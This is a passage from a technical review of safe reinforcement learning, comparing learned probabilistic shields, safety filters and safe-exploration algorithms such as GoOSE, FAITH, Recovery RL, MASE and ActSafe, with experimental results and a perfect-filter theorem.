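*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an agent and its shield depend on the same data. The agent knows which states each action can lead to, but not how likely each one is. It counts the outcomes it observes, and from time to time an algorithm uses these counts to estimate the probabilities and compute a new shield.

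The estimate is usually a range for each probability. A robust shield uses the worst values in the ranges, and an optimistic shield uses the best. If an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the robust shield blocks the action and the optimistic one permits it.

They compared three ways of estimating the probabilities. The first uses ranges that contain all the true values with at least 90% confidence, which requires a lot of data. For example, if a model had 5,000 uncertain transitions, a standard bound would require about 2,300 visits to a state-action pair to determine its probabilities to within five percentage points. The second starts from assumed ranges and updates them with each new count, but has no guarantee for finite data. The third uses a single estimate for each probability, without a range.

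By default, the experiments used a robust shield with the updated ranges. The shield permits an action if the agent can then keep its risk over the next 100 steps to at most 5%. If no action passes, it permits those whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's. The agent learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term reward of each action.

There were five simulated environments:

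- In *aircraft*, the agent avoids another plane that changes altitude at random.
- In *antlion*, an ant walks around a predator and may slip towards it.
- In *sinkholes*, the agent looks for goals of different value among holes.
- In *crossroads*, it chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one.
- In *gravity*, it visits checkpoints near a gravity well and may fall in.

Brorholt and colleagues ran each of 21 configurations 100 times. The table shows the average reward of the final strategy under the default shield, with its probability of an unsafe episode in brackets. The columns differ only in the number of episodes between shield updates.

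| Environment | 250 episodes | 1,000 episodes (default) | 2,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94 (12.9%) | 14.89 (8.3%) | 14.72 (7.0%) |
| Antlion | −10.74 (9.7%) | 5.27 (4.5%) | 6.06 (4.0%) |
| Sinkholes | 78.71 (5.4%) | 57.05 (3.6%) | 57.93 (3.6%) |
| Crossroads | 5.12 (0.0%) | 5.12 (0.0%) | 5.12 (0.0%) |
| Gravity | −2.32 (0.0%) | 8.27 (3.9%) | 12.92 (8.2%) |

The effect of not knowing the true probabilities is clearest in the gravity environment. Without a shield, the agent earned a reward of 30.35, but 99.2% of its episodes were unsafe. With a shield computed from the true probabilities, it earned 19.86 and 4.5% of episodes were unsafe. With a learned shield, 3.9% were unsafe, but the agent earned only 8.27. So at about the same level of risk, the agent lost more than half of the available reward because the shield had to be learned.

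Brorholt and colleagues found that updating the shield more often did not reliably help, and that no interval was best in every environment. In antlion, updating every 250 episodes led to a worse and less safe strategy than updating every 2,000, perhaps because the shield began to restrict the agent before it had seen much. In sinkholes, frequent updates raised the reward.

### Risky actions and unfamiliar ones

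A robust shield blocks an action if its worst case is bad enough, so it blocks both actions that proved risky in the data and actions that the agent has hardly tried. The agent then collects no data about the latter, so their uncertainty ranges stay wide and the shield keeps blocking them. This resembles the turn-off phenomenon, except that the shield, rather than the controller, suppresses the informative actions.

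Maps of the states visited in antlion show that the agent explored most freely without a shield or with one based on the true probabilities. With a shield based on either kind of probability range, it reached the goal along a few narrow paths. With one based on single estimates, it hardly left the area around the start. This may be because the formula for these estimates treats all possible outcomes of an untried action as equally likely, which makes a rare slip towards the predator look common.

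A cautious shield can even produce a less safe strategy. In the aircraft environment, the final strategy under the default robust shield was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, compared with 5.2% under one of the shields that did not assume the worst. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent first finds an imperfect route, which looks fairly safe because the agent has used it often. The shield then keeps the agent on this route, even if a safer one exists that the agent has never tried. The shield also had to use its fallback rule for most decisions in this environment, so the 5% limit rarely determined which actions were permitted.

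To get the agent off these routes, Brorholt and colleagues gave it a 5% chance at each step of ignoring the shield and choosing at random from all actions. They also tested a version that chose its random actions only from those the shield permitted. That agent stopped trying new actions once the shield had found an acceptable route. In some environments this made no significant difference to the reward, because the first route was good enough. In the antlion and gravity environments, it prevented the agent from finding better routes.

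This experiment supports the second premise by showing that access to more actions can improve the data, but its remedy gives up the safety that the premise assumes. In an episode of 100 steps, the agent ignores the shield five times on average. Training was still fairly safe in practice, since in most environments the agent had about as many violations as with the shield based on true probabilities. But nothing limits the danger of a random action, so the method would be unsuitable where a single failure is unacceptable.

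Other ways to avoid the narrow routes also have drawbacks. Brorholt and colleagues suggest starting with an optimistic shield and making it stricter later, which would put most of the risk at the beginning, when the model is worst. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022), the algorithm learns a model from records of the agent's exploration, so the agent starts exploring an unknown environment before there is a learned model on which to base a shield. Looking fewer steps ahead also permits more actions. In gravity, reducing the lookahead from 100 steps to 6 raised the reward from 8.27 to 24.61, but the final strategy was unsafe 47.1% of the time.

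Even a shield that blocks only dangerous actions prevents an agent from collecting some useful data. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Without a shield, an agent learns that an action is dangerous by trying it and losing reward. A shielded agent can't learn this way, so it can rate a dangerous action as highly as a safe one.

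Könighofer and colleagues found that shielded agents performed better during training, but once the shield was removed, most of their final strategies were less safe than those of unshielded agents. Penalizing the agent for every blocked action did not solve the problem. The researchers conclude that such agents also need their shield after training. With a permanent shield, the missing data about blocked actions matters much less, because the agent will never be able to take them.

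### When fewer actions speed up learning

A smaller set of actions can also lead to better data. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) describe an environment with three regions. One contains the goal, one is a harmless dead end, and one carries a small chance of disaster. An agent that initially chooses at random spends only a third of its episodes in the goal region. A shield that blocks the other two regions triples its useful episodes.

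This shield blocks more than safety requires: the dead end is safe, but the agent could never reach its goal from there. Carr and colleagues found in experiments that shields can make agents learn faster and perform better in tasks with rare rewards. They suggest that even an overly restrictive shield can help an agent get started, and that the designer can gradually remove it later if the blocked states are undesirable but not critical.

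Carr's and Brorholt's agents have nearly the same knowledge, since both know which transitions are possible but not their probabilities, but their safety requirements differ. Carr and colleagues require the agent to avoid bad states with certainty and reach the goal with probability 1. Whether a strategy can do this depends only on which transitions are possible, so their shield is correct from the start and more data would not change it. Brorholt and colleagues tolerate a 5% risk, so they need the probabilities, and their shield blocks many actions only because it lacks data. Restricting an agent is much more likely to help when the designer already knows that the blocked actions are useless or dangerous.

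More recent experiments fit this explanation. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested shields in two small grid worlds, with five training runs for each setting. On a slippery cliff, shielded agents earned high rewards early. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into lava. In a world with an adversary, the unshielded agent never learned to avoid capture, and its reward stayed low. An agent that keeps getting caught sees little of the later parts of the task, so its data is poor even though it is allowed to take any action.

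The same idea can save time even when safety is not at stake. Action masking removes actions that make no sense in the current state, such as harvesting before anything has grown. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) cites earlier work in which masking made training more efficient than penalising such actions, especially when there were many of them. It extends masking to continuous actions, such as steering angles, and uses sets of safe actions as masks in some of its tests. (Oh and colleagues also report faster convergence under a safety filter.)

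These results don't show that a designer should certify a smaller safe set, because a designer with a large certified set can add a mask for the current task and replace it when the task changes. Certifying only the actions needed for one task would mean repeating the certification for the next.

### Enlarging the set only where the task needs it

SafeOpt and SafeMDP take many measurements at the edge of the safe set, because that is where they can enlarge it. In *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) point out that this is wasteful if the best decision is already known to be safe. Their algorithm, GoOSE, enlarges the safe set only when the task requires it.

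GoOSE works with any existing learning algorithm, including one that ignores safety. It maintains a pessimistic set of decisions that are safe with high probability and an optimistic set of decisions that could still turn out to be safe. The learning algorithm proposes a decision from the optimistic set. If the decision is also in the pessimistic set, the system tries it. Otherwise, GoOSE makes safe measurements that could help determine whether the decision is safe. It continues until it can certify the decision or finds that it can't at the required accuracy, in which case the learning algorithm has to propose another.

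The dial with seven settings shows how many measurements this can save. Suppose the operator wants the highest output, which setting 2 provides. Measuring the safety score of setting 0 to within 0.3 is enough to certify setting 2. To certify setting 5 as well, the system must measure the score of setting 4 to within 0.2, which takes more than twice as many measurements as an accuracy of 0.3 would. GoOSE makes these extra measurements only if the learning algorithm proposes setting 5 or 6.

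The learner will still propose distant settings if its model predicts that they might give a higher output. GoOSE therefore saves data only when the learner can rule out distant settings without trying them. If every safe setting could be the best, or if the aim is to learn the whole function, GoOSE may have to explore as much as SafeOpt. Turchetta and colleagues prove that GoOSE keeps the same worst-case guarantees as earlier methods, and in their experiments it needed much less data.

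GoOSE also uses existing data more efficiently than SafeMDP. When certifying each state in a chain as safe allows the next to be certified, SafeMDP adds one state per iteration, whereas GoOSE adds the whole chain at once. This enlarges the certified set without new measurements.

GoOSE weakens the case for making the safe set as large as possible, but it still needs a goal and a safe set that can grow towards it. Broad exploration makes more sense for a robot whose future tasks are unknown, because nobody can predict which parts of the safe set will matter.

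### How many extra samples safety requires

In reward-free reinforcement learning, a system first explores without any reward, then has to find a good strategy for whatever reward someone specifies. It needs a model that is accurate in any situation a future task might involve, so one might expect safety restrictions to be especially harmful.

*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) concludes that safe exploration needs nearly the same number of samples as unrestricted exploration, apart from constant factors. The unrestricted method it cites for comparison needs a number of samples roughly proportional to S²A/ε², for S states, A actions and an error of ε.

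The result assumes that the system starts with a strategy known to be safe, and that safety means a cap on the expected cost. Because the cap applies to the expected cost, the system can mix strategies. Suppose the cap is 0.2 per episode, the known strategy costs 0.1 on average, and a more informative one costs 0.6. If the system chooses the informative strategy at random in one episode out of five, its expected cost is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2, which is exactly at the cap. It then needs about five times as many episodes to collect the same data as it would if it always used the informative strategy. This constant factor would not count as additional sample complexity, but it would matter in practice to someone running an expensive robot.

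Mixing does not work under a hard constraint, because the system is not allowed to use a dangerous strategy even once. Extra samples, however many, cannot replace data from states the system is never allowed to visit. Requiring every strategy to be safe with high probability causes similar problems, as the turbulence simulation by Brogat-Motte and colleagues showed.

However, a system may need only a small part of that missing data to stay safe. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) describes a controller that collects data when its safety filter can't find an action that is certain to be safe with some margin. The paper proves that after a certain number of measurements, the filter can find such an action everywhere in the safe set. It also proves that if the system can measure often enough, then with high probability it will take that many measurements before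 it could leave the set, so the filter becomes reliable in time.

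## Whether a larger safe set allows better behaviour

A larger safe set could also improve the behaviour of a machine that has stopped learning. Enlarging the set cannot lower the best attainable return (the total reward, with later rewards counting for less), because every strategy in the original set is still available. It raises the best attainable return only if the designer adds a strategy that has a higher return than any in the original set.

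### What blocking an action costs

A delivery robot starts at a depot with a half-empty battery. It can deliver to a nearby customer, wait, or drive to a charging station for a reward of −1. From the charging station, it can deliver to the same nearby customer or to a distant one, which earns a reward of 10. Driving straight from the depot to the distant customer is unsafe because the battery could run out in traffic. The other five actions are safe. A delivery ends the run, and later rewards are not discounted.

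| Actions the filter permits | Best return if the nearby customer pays 4 | Best return if the nearby customer pays 12 |
|---|---|---|
| all five safe actions | 9 | 12 |
| all except waiting | 9 | 12 |
| all except driving to the charging station | 4 | 12 |
| only charging and the distant delivery | 9 | 9 |

For a known task, the size of the safe set hardly matters as long as the set includes the actions that the best strategy uses. If the nearby customer pays 4, blocking the drive to the charging station reduces the return by more than half, even though that drive earns less than any other action. Blocking waiting doesn't reduce the return. A filter that permits only the two actions in the best strategy does as well as one that permits all five.

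If the nearby customer pays 12, the two-action filter becomes the worst of the four. This can happen to any filter that blocks a safe action. If filter A blocks an action that filter B permits in a state the machine can reach, then a task that rewards only that action in that state gives a positive return with B and nothing with A. So one filter can do as well as another on every task only if it permits every useful action the other permits. A designer who does not know the task therefore has a reason to want the largest safe set.

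### The perfect-filter theorem

A learner behind a filter might fail to find the best strategy the filter permits. Oh and colleagues prove that learning can still reach the best safe return if the filter is perfect. Many researchers have assumed instead that filters interfere with learning and limit what a system can achieve.

They compare two decision problems. A safety-critical Markov decision process is an ordinary one with a set of failure states added. The goal is to find the strategy with the highest expected return among those that avoid failure with probability 1. In the filtered Markov decision process, the learner may propose any action, including unsafe ones. If it proposes a in state s, the machine performs φ(s, a), where φ is the filter, and the reward and next state depend on that action. The learner needs no information about the filter.

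The filter is perfect if two conditions hold in every state of Ω, the largest safe set:

- φ(s, a) is in A_safe(s) for every action a, and
- φ(s, a) = a for every action a in A_safe(s).

The definition leaves open which safe action replaces an unsafe one. The theorem makes three claims:

1. Whatever the learner proposes during training, the machine never leaves Ω.
2. A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one.
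3. If a strategy's return in the filtered problem is within ε of the best possible, then running it through the same filter is safe and earns within ε of the best safe strategy.

The first claim holds because the machine starts in Ω and every action it performs keeps it there. The second holds because the filtered problem is itself an ordinary Markov decision process, so existing convergence proofs apply to it. (The algorithm's other requirements, such as trying actions often enough, must still hold.)

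The proof of the third claim compares two Bellman equations. A Bellman equation expresses the best return from a state, V(s), in terms of the best return from the next state, s′. With discount factor γ, the filtered problem has

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] },

where s′ results from performing φ(s, a). The safety-critical problem has

V(s) = max over a in A_safe(s) of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }.

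As a ranges over all actions, φ(s, a) takes every value in A_safe(s) and no others, so both equations maximize over the same actions. Since γ is below 1, each equation has only one bounded solution, so the best return is the same in both problems. A strategy also has the same return in the filtered problem as when the machine runs it through the filter, because the machine performs the same actions. A shortfall of at most ε from the best return in one problem is therefore a shortfall of at most ε in the other.

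The same steps work for a safe filter that permits fewer actions, provided it leaves permitted actions unchanged and replaces all others with permitted ones. Learning then approaches the best return within the smaller set. Any lasting loss comes from the safe actions the filter blocks, not from filtering itself. If the filter blocks the drive to the charging station, the delivery robot will never earn more than 4, however long it trains.

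### When the theorem applies

A perfect filter requires the designer to know Ω, whereas a learned model gives only a certified set. Training must also start inside Ω.

For the theorem to apply, the dynamics, the rewards and the filter must stay the same throughout. A system that enlarges its safe set as it learns breaks this condition each time the filter changes, because the learner then has a different problem to solve. In the experiments of Brorholt and colleagues, the reward dropped when the shield first changed, after 1,000 episodes, and recovered as the agent adapted. If the filter eventually stops changing, the theorem can apply from then on.

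When a designer tolerates some risk, a shield that does not know the learner's strategy may also be unable to permit every safe strategy while blocking every unsafe one. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by making the learner reveal part of its strategy. With each action, the learner declares how much risk to reserve for each state it might reach next. The shield permits the choice if the expected reserve, under the worst-case probabilities in the model, does not exceed the risk still available.

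In the earlier example, the system reaches s₁ or s₂ with equal probability and is allowed to fail with probability up to 0.5. The learner can reserve a risk of 1 for s₁ and 0 for s₂, or the reverse, since both average 0.5, but it cannot reserve 1 for both. This allows all three safe strategies and rules out the unsafe one. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, their shield admits exactly the strategies that are safe under the uncertain model. In their experiments, the return improved as more samples made the model more precise. These samples must be collected before the shield is built, so the method does not provide a safe way to collect them.

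### Learning can still be slow

The theorem describes the end result of learning but doesn't limit how long learning takes. A filter can slow learning by hiding how large the learner's mistakes are. Suppose the safe speeds for a robot run from 0 to 2, and the best speed is 1.5. If the filter picks the safe speed nearest to each proposal, proposals of 3, 5 and 9 all make the robot drive at 2 and earn the same reward, so the learner gets no signal that 3 is closer to the best speed than 9.

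Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. They compare algorithms that treat the filter as part of the environment, as Oh and colleagues do, with algorithms that treat it as part of the strategy and calculate each update through it. The best achievable return is the same for both. In experiments with a common algorithm for deterministic strategies, however, several runs failed to converge when the filter was treated as part of the strategy, which did not happen when it was treated as part of the environment.

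A common remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed and performed actions. This often helped, but the penalty also changes the goal, and a large penalty made performance much worse on a pendulum task. With another algorithm, penalties slightly lowered the return in a navigation task where the shortest route passes close to obstacles. A learner that avoids corrections may stay away from the edge of the safe set, and then it gains little from a filter that permits actions there.

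### A simulated car with two filters

Oh and colleagues tested their theorem on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated problems for safe reinforcement learning. In both, a small car drives inside a square wall. In *Goal*, the car has to reach a fixed point without hitting the wall or any of four pillars. In *Circle*, it gets more reward for driving fast along a circle and must not cross the wall.

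The car's observations have 40 values in one task and 72 in the other, far too many to calculate Ω exactly, so Oh and colleagues used two approximate filters. Both use a fallback strategy that had learned to avoid failure. The value-based filter uses a neural network's estimate of safety. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback strategy, and permits the action if the car can safely slow almost to a stop. A stationary car stays safe, so this check guarantees safety. It can also block safe actions, since the car might have been able to keep driving safely without stopping.

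They compared the filters with two baselines. One was soft actor-critic, the same learning algorithm they used with the filters, but its only protection was that a violation ended the episode. The other was constrained policy optimization, which limits expected violations. They trained each method five times with different random seeds.

The car committed no violations in any run with the rollout-based filter. It committed some with the value-based filter, but fewer than with either baseline. The final returns with both filters equalled or exceeded those of the baselines. In *Circle*, the rollout-based filter also led to faster learning and a much higher return than any other method. Oh and colleagues suggest that the reward encourages speeds at which a car without the filter often hits the wall, so the filter prevents many wasted episodes. In *Goal*, the direct route is often clear, and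 the filter made less difference to the speed of learning.

These results fit the theorem, but they can't rule out that the filters reduce return, because the best safe return in these tasks is unknown and the baselines may have fallen short of it too. Oh and colleagues also tried several thresholds for the value-based filter and kept the one with the best return and fewest violations.

The zero violations were counted only while the task strategy trained. Before that, the safety strategy had trained in the simulator for two million steps, 20 times the budget for *Goal*, and could crash there without harm. The rollout-based filter also needs a simulator to check each action. A real car would need a good model before it could start learning safely, which is another form of the circularity of safe exploration.

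### The price of an over-restrictive filter

It is easier to measure how much a filter reduces performance when the best safe strategy is known. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used a point that moves along a line, can accelerate or brake at a rate of up to 1, and must stay within 1 unit of the centre. The reward is highest 2 units from the centre, so the best safe strategy is to go to the edge of the permitted range and stop there. The same algorithm was trained with each of several filters. Returns closer to zero are better.

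| Filter | Return | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated best strategy, for comparison | −219.37 | 100% |
| Exact safety function | −219.40 | 100% |
| FAITH's learned filter | −220.64 | 100% |
| Simplified model, cautious setting | −241.39 | 99.95% |
| Simplified model, bold setting | −187.46 | 0% |

With the exact safety function, the learner came within 0.03 of the optimum, as the theorem predicts. The cautious filter made the return 10% worse. This filter comes from a simplified model in which the point can change speed instantly, and filters of this kind usually limit the speed to a fixed multiple of the distance from the edge. One unit from the edge, the point can stop from a speed of √2, or about 1.41, but the cautious setting would limit it to 0.5 and the bold setting would allow up to 3. The bold setting produced a higher return than any safe strategy can, but the point left the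 permitted range in every run. A higher return is therefore a good sign only if the added actions are safe.

### Learned filters for a humanoid robot

FAITH is meant for machines whose safe set nobody can calculate. One neural network estimates the greatest harm that would follow an action if the machine then did its best to avoid harm. A second learns the least harmful action in each state. A third, the filter, learns to change each proposed action as little as possible while keeping the predicted harm below a limit. The task strategy trains with this filter in place and receives only the task reward. If no action looks safe, a case that the definition of a perfect filter doesn't cover, the filter shifts the proposed action towards the one with the least predicted harm.

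Zhang and colleagues tested FAITH on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that had to stay out of protected areas, such as the space around a person. The robot followed walking commands in both tasks, and in the second it was also pushed at the start. The table gives results from 4,096 runs per task. The speed limits come from the same kind of simplified model as before, applied to the robot's walking speed.

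| Filter | Walking: safe runs | Walking: return | Pushed: safe runs | Pushed: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123.2 |
| Speed limit, most cautious | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 115.5 |
| Speed limit, moderate | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117.1 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80.0 |

In the walking task, the most cautious speed limit was as safe as FAITH, but it reduced the return by 14% compared with running unfiltered, while FAITH reduced it by less than 3%. FAITH had a smaller advantage over a well-chosen, moderate speed limit, which gave almost the same return but had about 12 unsafe runs instead of two.

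After the robot was pushed, FAITH was slightly safer than the most cautious speed limit but earned 31% less reward. When the robot could not both keep its balance and stay clear of the protected area, it fell away from the area. Giving up balance to protect a person is sensible, but the safety gain was small, so it is unclear whether FAITH needed to lose that much reward.

FAITH does not make exploration safe. Its filter changes almost nothing at first and learns from recorded violations, so early training has to take place in a simulator. The finished filter also has no formal guarantee, because of learning errors. Zhang and colleagues ran the controller on a physical humanoid, but only as a demonstration without safety statistics.

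### Training with the filter in place

The theorem assumes that the learner trains behind the same filter it will use afterwards. In a version of the *Circle* task, Zhang and colleagues got an average return of 19.20 when the strategy trained behind the filter and 8.96 when it did not.

The way a filter corrects actions matters more when the strategy can't adapt to it. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests two learned filters on a simulated four-legged robot with a fixed strategy for walking to the right. One filter switched to a fallback action whenever the proposed action looked unsafe. It often stopped the robot from making progress and kept it safe in only 38% of 50 trials. The other filter searched for a safe action close to the proposed one, which kept the robot safe in every trial and let it keep walking.

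Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, found the same need for joint training in a competitive game. Two four-legged robots start at opposite ends of a small field, and each tries to reach the other's end first. A robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses immediately. Robots trained with a learned filter won 76.5% of their simulated games against eight other methods, the best of which won 56.0%. Adding the filter to the four unfiltered methods after training made them safer but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points. In a version with an attacker and a defender, adding the filter after training cut the highest of these win rates from 68.1% to 46.0%, because the filter kept overriding the actions of strategies trained without it.

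Wu and colleagues also extend the perfect-filter theorem to two players. If neither player can gain by changing strategy in the filtered game, neither can gain by switching to another safe strategy in the original game. The theorem doesn't cover opponents who take risks, and extending it to imperfect filters is an open problem.

### What "complex behaviour" can mean

Mazouz and colleagues give complex behaviour as one reason for wanting many permissible strategies, but they do not define the term. None of their simulated systems had a task to complete, so their results are not evidence for or against this part of the argument.

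Better behaviour could mean skill that a learner would struggle to develop while also learning not to crash. Wu and colleagues' robots learned to feint and to stop and turn abruptly, and these moves appeared noticeably earlier with the filter than without it. Against a human, the robot reached the line in seven of ten physical trials as attacker and held the human off in seven of ten as defender. This is the best evidence so far that complex behaviour can develop within a safe set. It doesn't show that the size of the set was responsible, because Wu and colleagues did not compare larger and smaller safe sets.

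Complex behaviour can also mean doing many different tasks with one safe set. Neither Ω nor A_safe(s) depends on the reward, so a designer needs to compute a filter only once for any number of tasks, as Oh and colleagues point out. The dynamics and the failure states must stay the same, though, and ordinary changes can alter them. A robot that picks up a heavy load has new dynamics, and a vase on the table adds new failure states. Even *Goal* and *Circle* have different failure states, because only *Goal* has pillars.

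Researchers have tested simple forms of filter reuse. When Zhang and colleagues kept a finished FAITH filter and trained a new strategy with it in place for the same *Circle* task, the return was 18.46, close to the original 19.20, and there were no violations. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) reports that a learned filter reduced failures from 41% to 20% of runs for a strategy that had learned from rewards, and from 44% to 15% for one that had learned by imitation. However, the imitation strategy's unfinished runs rose from 4% to 28%.

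Reuse across tasks is harder. In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained one filter for five tasks, such as stacking blocks and putting bread in a basket, on several two-armed robots. In every task the robot had to avoid the same kind of obstacle. The filter reduced the collision rate in simulation from 64.1% to 39.8%, but task success also fell, from 32.2% to 23.7%. On robots not used in training, the collision rate fell to 49.8% and task success to 29.4%. The filter has no formal guarantee, and a 40% collision rate is far higher than a certified safe set would allow.

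Changing the safety constraint as well gives mixed results. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compares one general filter with separate filters that each handle one constraint. On a grabbing task, the general filter had a collision rate of 46%, against 48% or 56% for the separate ones, depending on the robot's observations. On a wiping task, the general filter did much worse in one setting, with 48% against 18%.

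The freedom to pursue goals set later has the clearest theoretical support, since a larger safe set is at least as good for every possible reward, but it has the least experimental support. Tabbara and colleagues tested their filter on the same five tasks they used to train it, and Zhang and colleagues reused theirs for the task it came from. To test this benefit directly, researchers could certify a large and a small safe set for one machine, then choose several unrelated tasks and compare what the machine can learn to do in each set.

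## Exploring safely without certifying a large set in advance

Computing a large safe set requires a model with reliable error bounds and often more computing power than is practical for a robot with many joints. Many methods skip this step and instead limit the average harm, train a second strategy to recover from dangerous situations, or test each new strategy against a learned model. These methods still need a substitute for the set, such as records of past accidents, a way to stop at any moment, or a cautious strategy that already works.

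### Limiting the average cost

In a constrained Markov decision process, the aim is to

maximize E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d,

where d is the cap and the cost might be 1 for every step the system spends in a hazard.

A standard way to solve this is to multiply the cost by a weight λ and subtract it from the reward. Training alternates between improving the strategy with λ fixed and adjusting λ. It raises λ while the average cost is above the cap d and lowers it while the average is below. If the cap is 20 and the strategy's cost is 35 per episode, λ rises until hazards are no longer worth the reward. This method requires no model and no initial safe set. But training adjusts λ only in response to costs the system has already incurred, so the system usually exceeds the cap while it learns.

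In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) tested two well-known algorithms of this kind on simulated robots that drive to a goal among hazards, with a cap of 20 per episode. Both learned to reach the goal, but they repeatedly exceeded the cap, especially early in training, and continued to do so after their performance levelled off.

### Recovery zones learned from accidents

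Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, split the work between two strategies. The task strategy pursues only the reward, and the recovery strategy only tries to avoid violations. A neural network called a safety critic decides which of them acts:

1. Before training, the designer collects records that include violations, for example by steering the robot into the nearest obstacle on purpose. The critic and the recovery strategy learn from these records.
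2. At each step, the task strategy proposes an action, and the critic estimates the risk of a later violation.
3. If the risk is at most a threshold ε, the robot performs the action. Otherwise, the recovery strategy chooses a different one.
4. Both strategies and the critic continue to learn from the new data.

The critic discounts distant violations, so the discount factor affects how early the recovery strategy takes over. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a crash that is certain to happen in five steps has an estimated risk of 0.9⁵ = 0.59, and one in 12 steps has a risk of 0.28. If ε is 0.3, the second case is below the threshold, so the recovery strategy does not take over even though the crash is unavoidable. A discount factor closer to 1 triggers the recovery strategy earlier, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that if it is too high, the critic's estimates hardly distinguish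 safe states from unsafe ones.

The Recovery RL paper compared methods by dividing the number of successes by the number of violations. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in six simulated tasks. In one of these, a robot had to pull a block out from among others without toppling any. The critic trained on 20,000 recorded steps for this task, but 1,000 were enough for good results. On a physical surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, the ratio was three times that of the next best method, but each method had only three runs.

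In most tasks, the recovery strategy was already in control when violations happened. The critic had detected the danger, but the recovery strategy could not get the robot out of it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest using the critic to call a human supervisor in such cases. They leave formal guarantees to future work.

### Stopping when no action is certified

Wachi and colleagues' method, MASE, gives a formal guarantee during learning. It limits the cost of each step to whatever remains of the cap on total cost. This is stricter than limiting the average across runs, because every run has to stay under the cap.

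MASE estimates the cost of each action as μ, with an error of at most Γ, and permits an action only if μ + Γ is within the limit. If no action in the new state passes this test, the system performs an emergency stop, which ends the episode and returns the system to the start. The learner then gets a penalty for the action that led to that state. The penalty is a constant divided by the smallest Γ among the available actions, so with a constant of 1, it is 2 when Γ is 0.5 and 100 when Γ is 0.01. Early stops, when Γ is still large, may well be false alarms, so they receive smaller penalties. MASE also revises old penalties as its estimates improve.

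If the error bounds hold everywhere with probability at least 1 − δ, then with at least that probability no run exceeds its limits. The stops also leave the best strategy available if that strategy always stays at least ζ below the limit and the error bound Γ is at most ζ/2. The estimate μ can exceed the true cost by at most Γ, so μ + Γ exceeds it by at most 2Γ ≤ ζ, and every action of the best strategy passes.

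The guarantee depends on the strong assumption that the emergency stop works from every state. MASE checks only the cost of the next action, so it would let a car drive towards a wall until a crash was one step away and then rely on the stop. A real car has no emergency stop that works that late. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, call the assumption restrictive because the stop can in effect halt time in any state.

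In the same driving tasks, MASE stayed under the cap in every episode. But each unsafe step adds 1 toward the cap of 20, so (ignoring discounting) the check blocks nothing until the robot has almost reached the cap. The result may come more from ending episodes in time than from avoiding hazards. MASE also ended with a lower reward than the other methods. Wachi and colleagues think this is because its cautious estimates trigger stops that cut exploration short.

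### ActSafe: explore first, then pursue the task

ActSafe, the algorithm that As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024) introduce in *ACTSAFE*, keeps the idea of a growing safe set but applies it to whole strategies. A strategy is safe if its expected total cost is at most d. The designer has to know at least one safe strategy at the start. The dynamics must be smooth enough for a Gaussian process to give valid error bounds, and the noise must be Gaussian. The theoretical version repeats four steps:

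1. Find all models that are consistent with the data so far.
2. For each strategy in the safe set, calculate its cost under the worst of these models. Add any other strategy that is so similar that its cost cannot exceed d.
3. From the safe set, choose the strategy that should visit the states and actions about which the model is least certain.
4. Run this strategy for one episode and update the model.

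After a fixed number of episodes, the algorithm stops exploring and chooses the strategy in the set whose reward is highest under the worst plausible model.

With high probability, every strategy it runs is safe, and the final one is within ε of the best strategy that this kind of expansion can reach. For a given ε, the number of episodes this takes grows at least as fast as the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length requires at least 64 times as many episodes.

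The similarity rule in step 2 is also very cautious. For example, episodes might have ten steps, a cost of at most 1 per step, Lipschitz constants of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If two strategies' actions always differ by 0.001, the rule allows for a difference of 1.01 in total cost. If the actions differ by 0.01, it allows for 10.1, which is more than the highest possible total cost of 10. The set can therefore grow only by adding strategies almost identical to known ones.

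The practical version of ActSafe drops this rule and never builds the set. It looks for the most informative strategy whose cost is at most d under the worst plausible model. This condition defines a safe set implicitly, so the algorithm can test whether a strategy belongs to it without listing the others. If the true dynamics are among the plausible models, the test is valid because the worst-case cost is at least as high as the true cost. A strategy can pass this test without resembling any known safe strategy, so the implicit set is not in general a subset of the theoretical one, although the paper describes it as one. This is an advantage, because a gap between safe strategies would stop SafeOpt but need not stop a method that tests each strategy directly.

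### What ActSafe achieved

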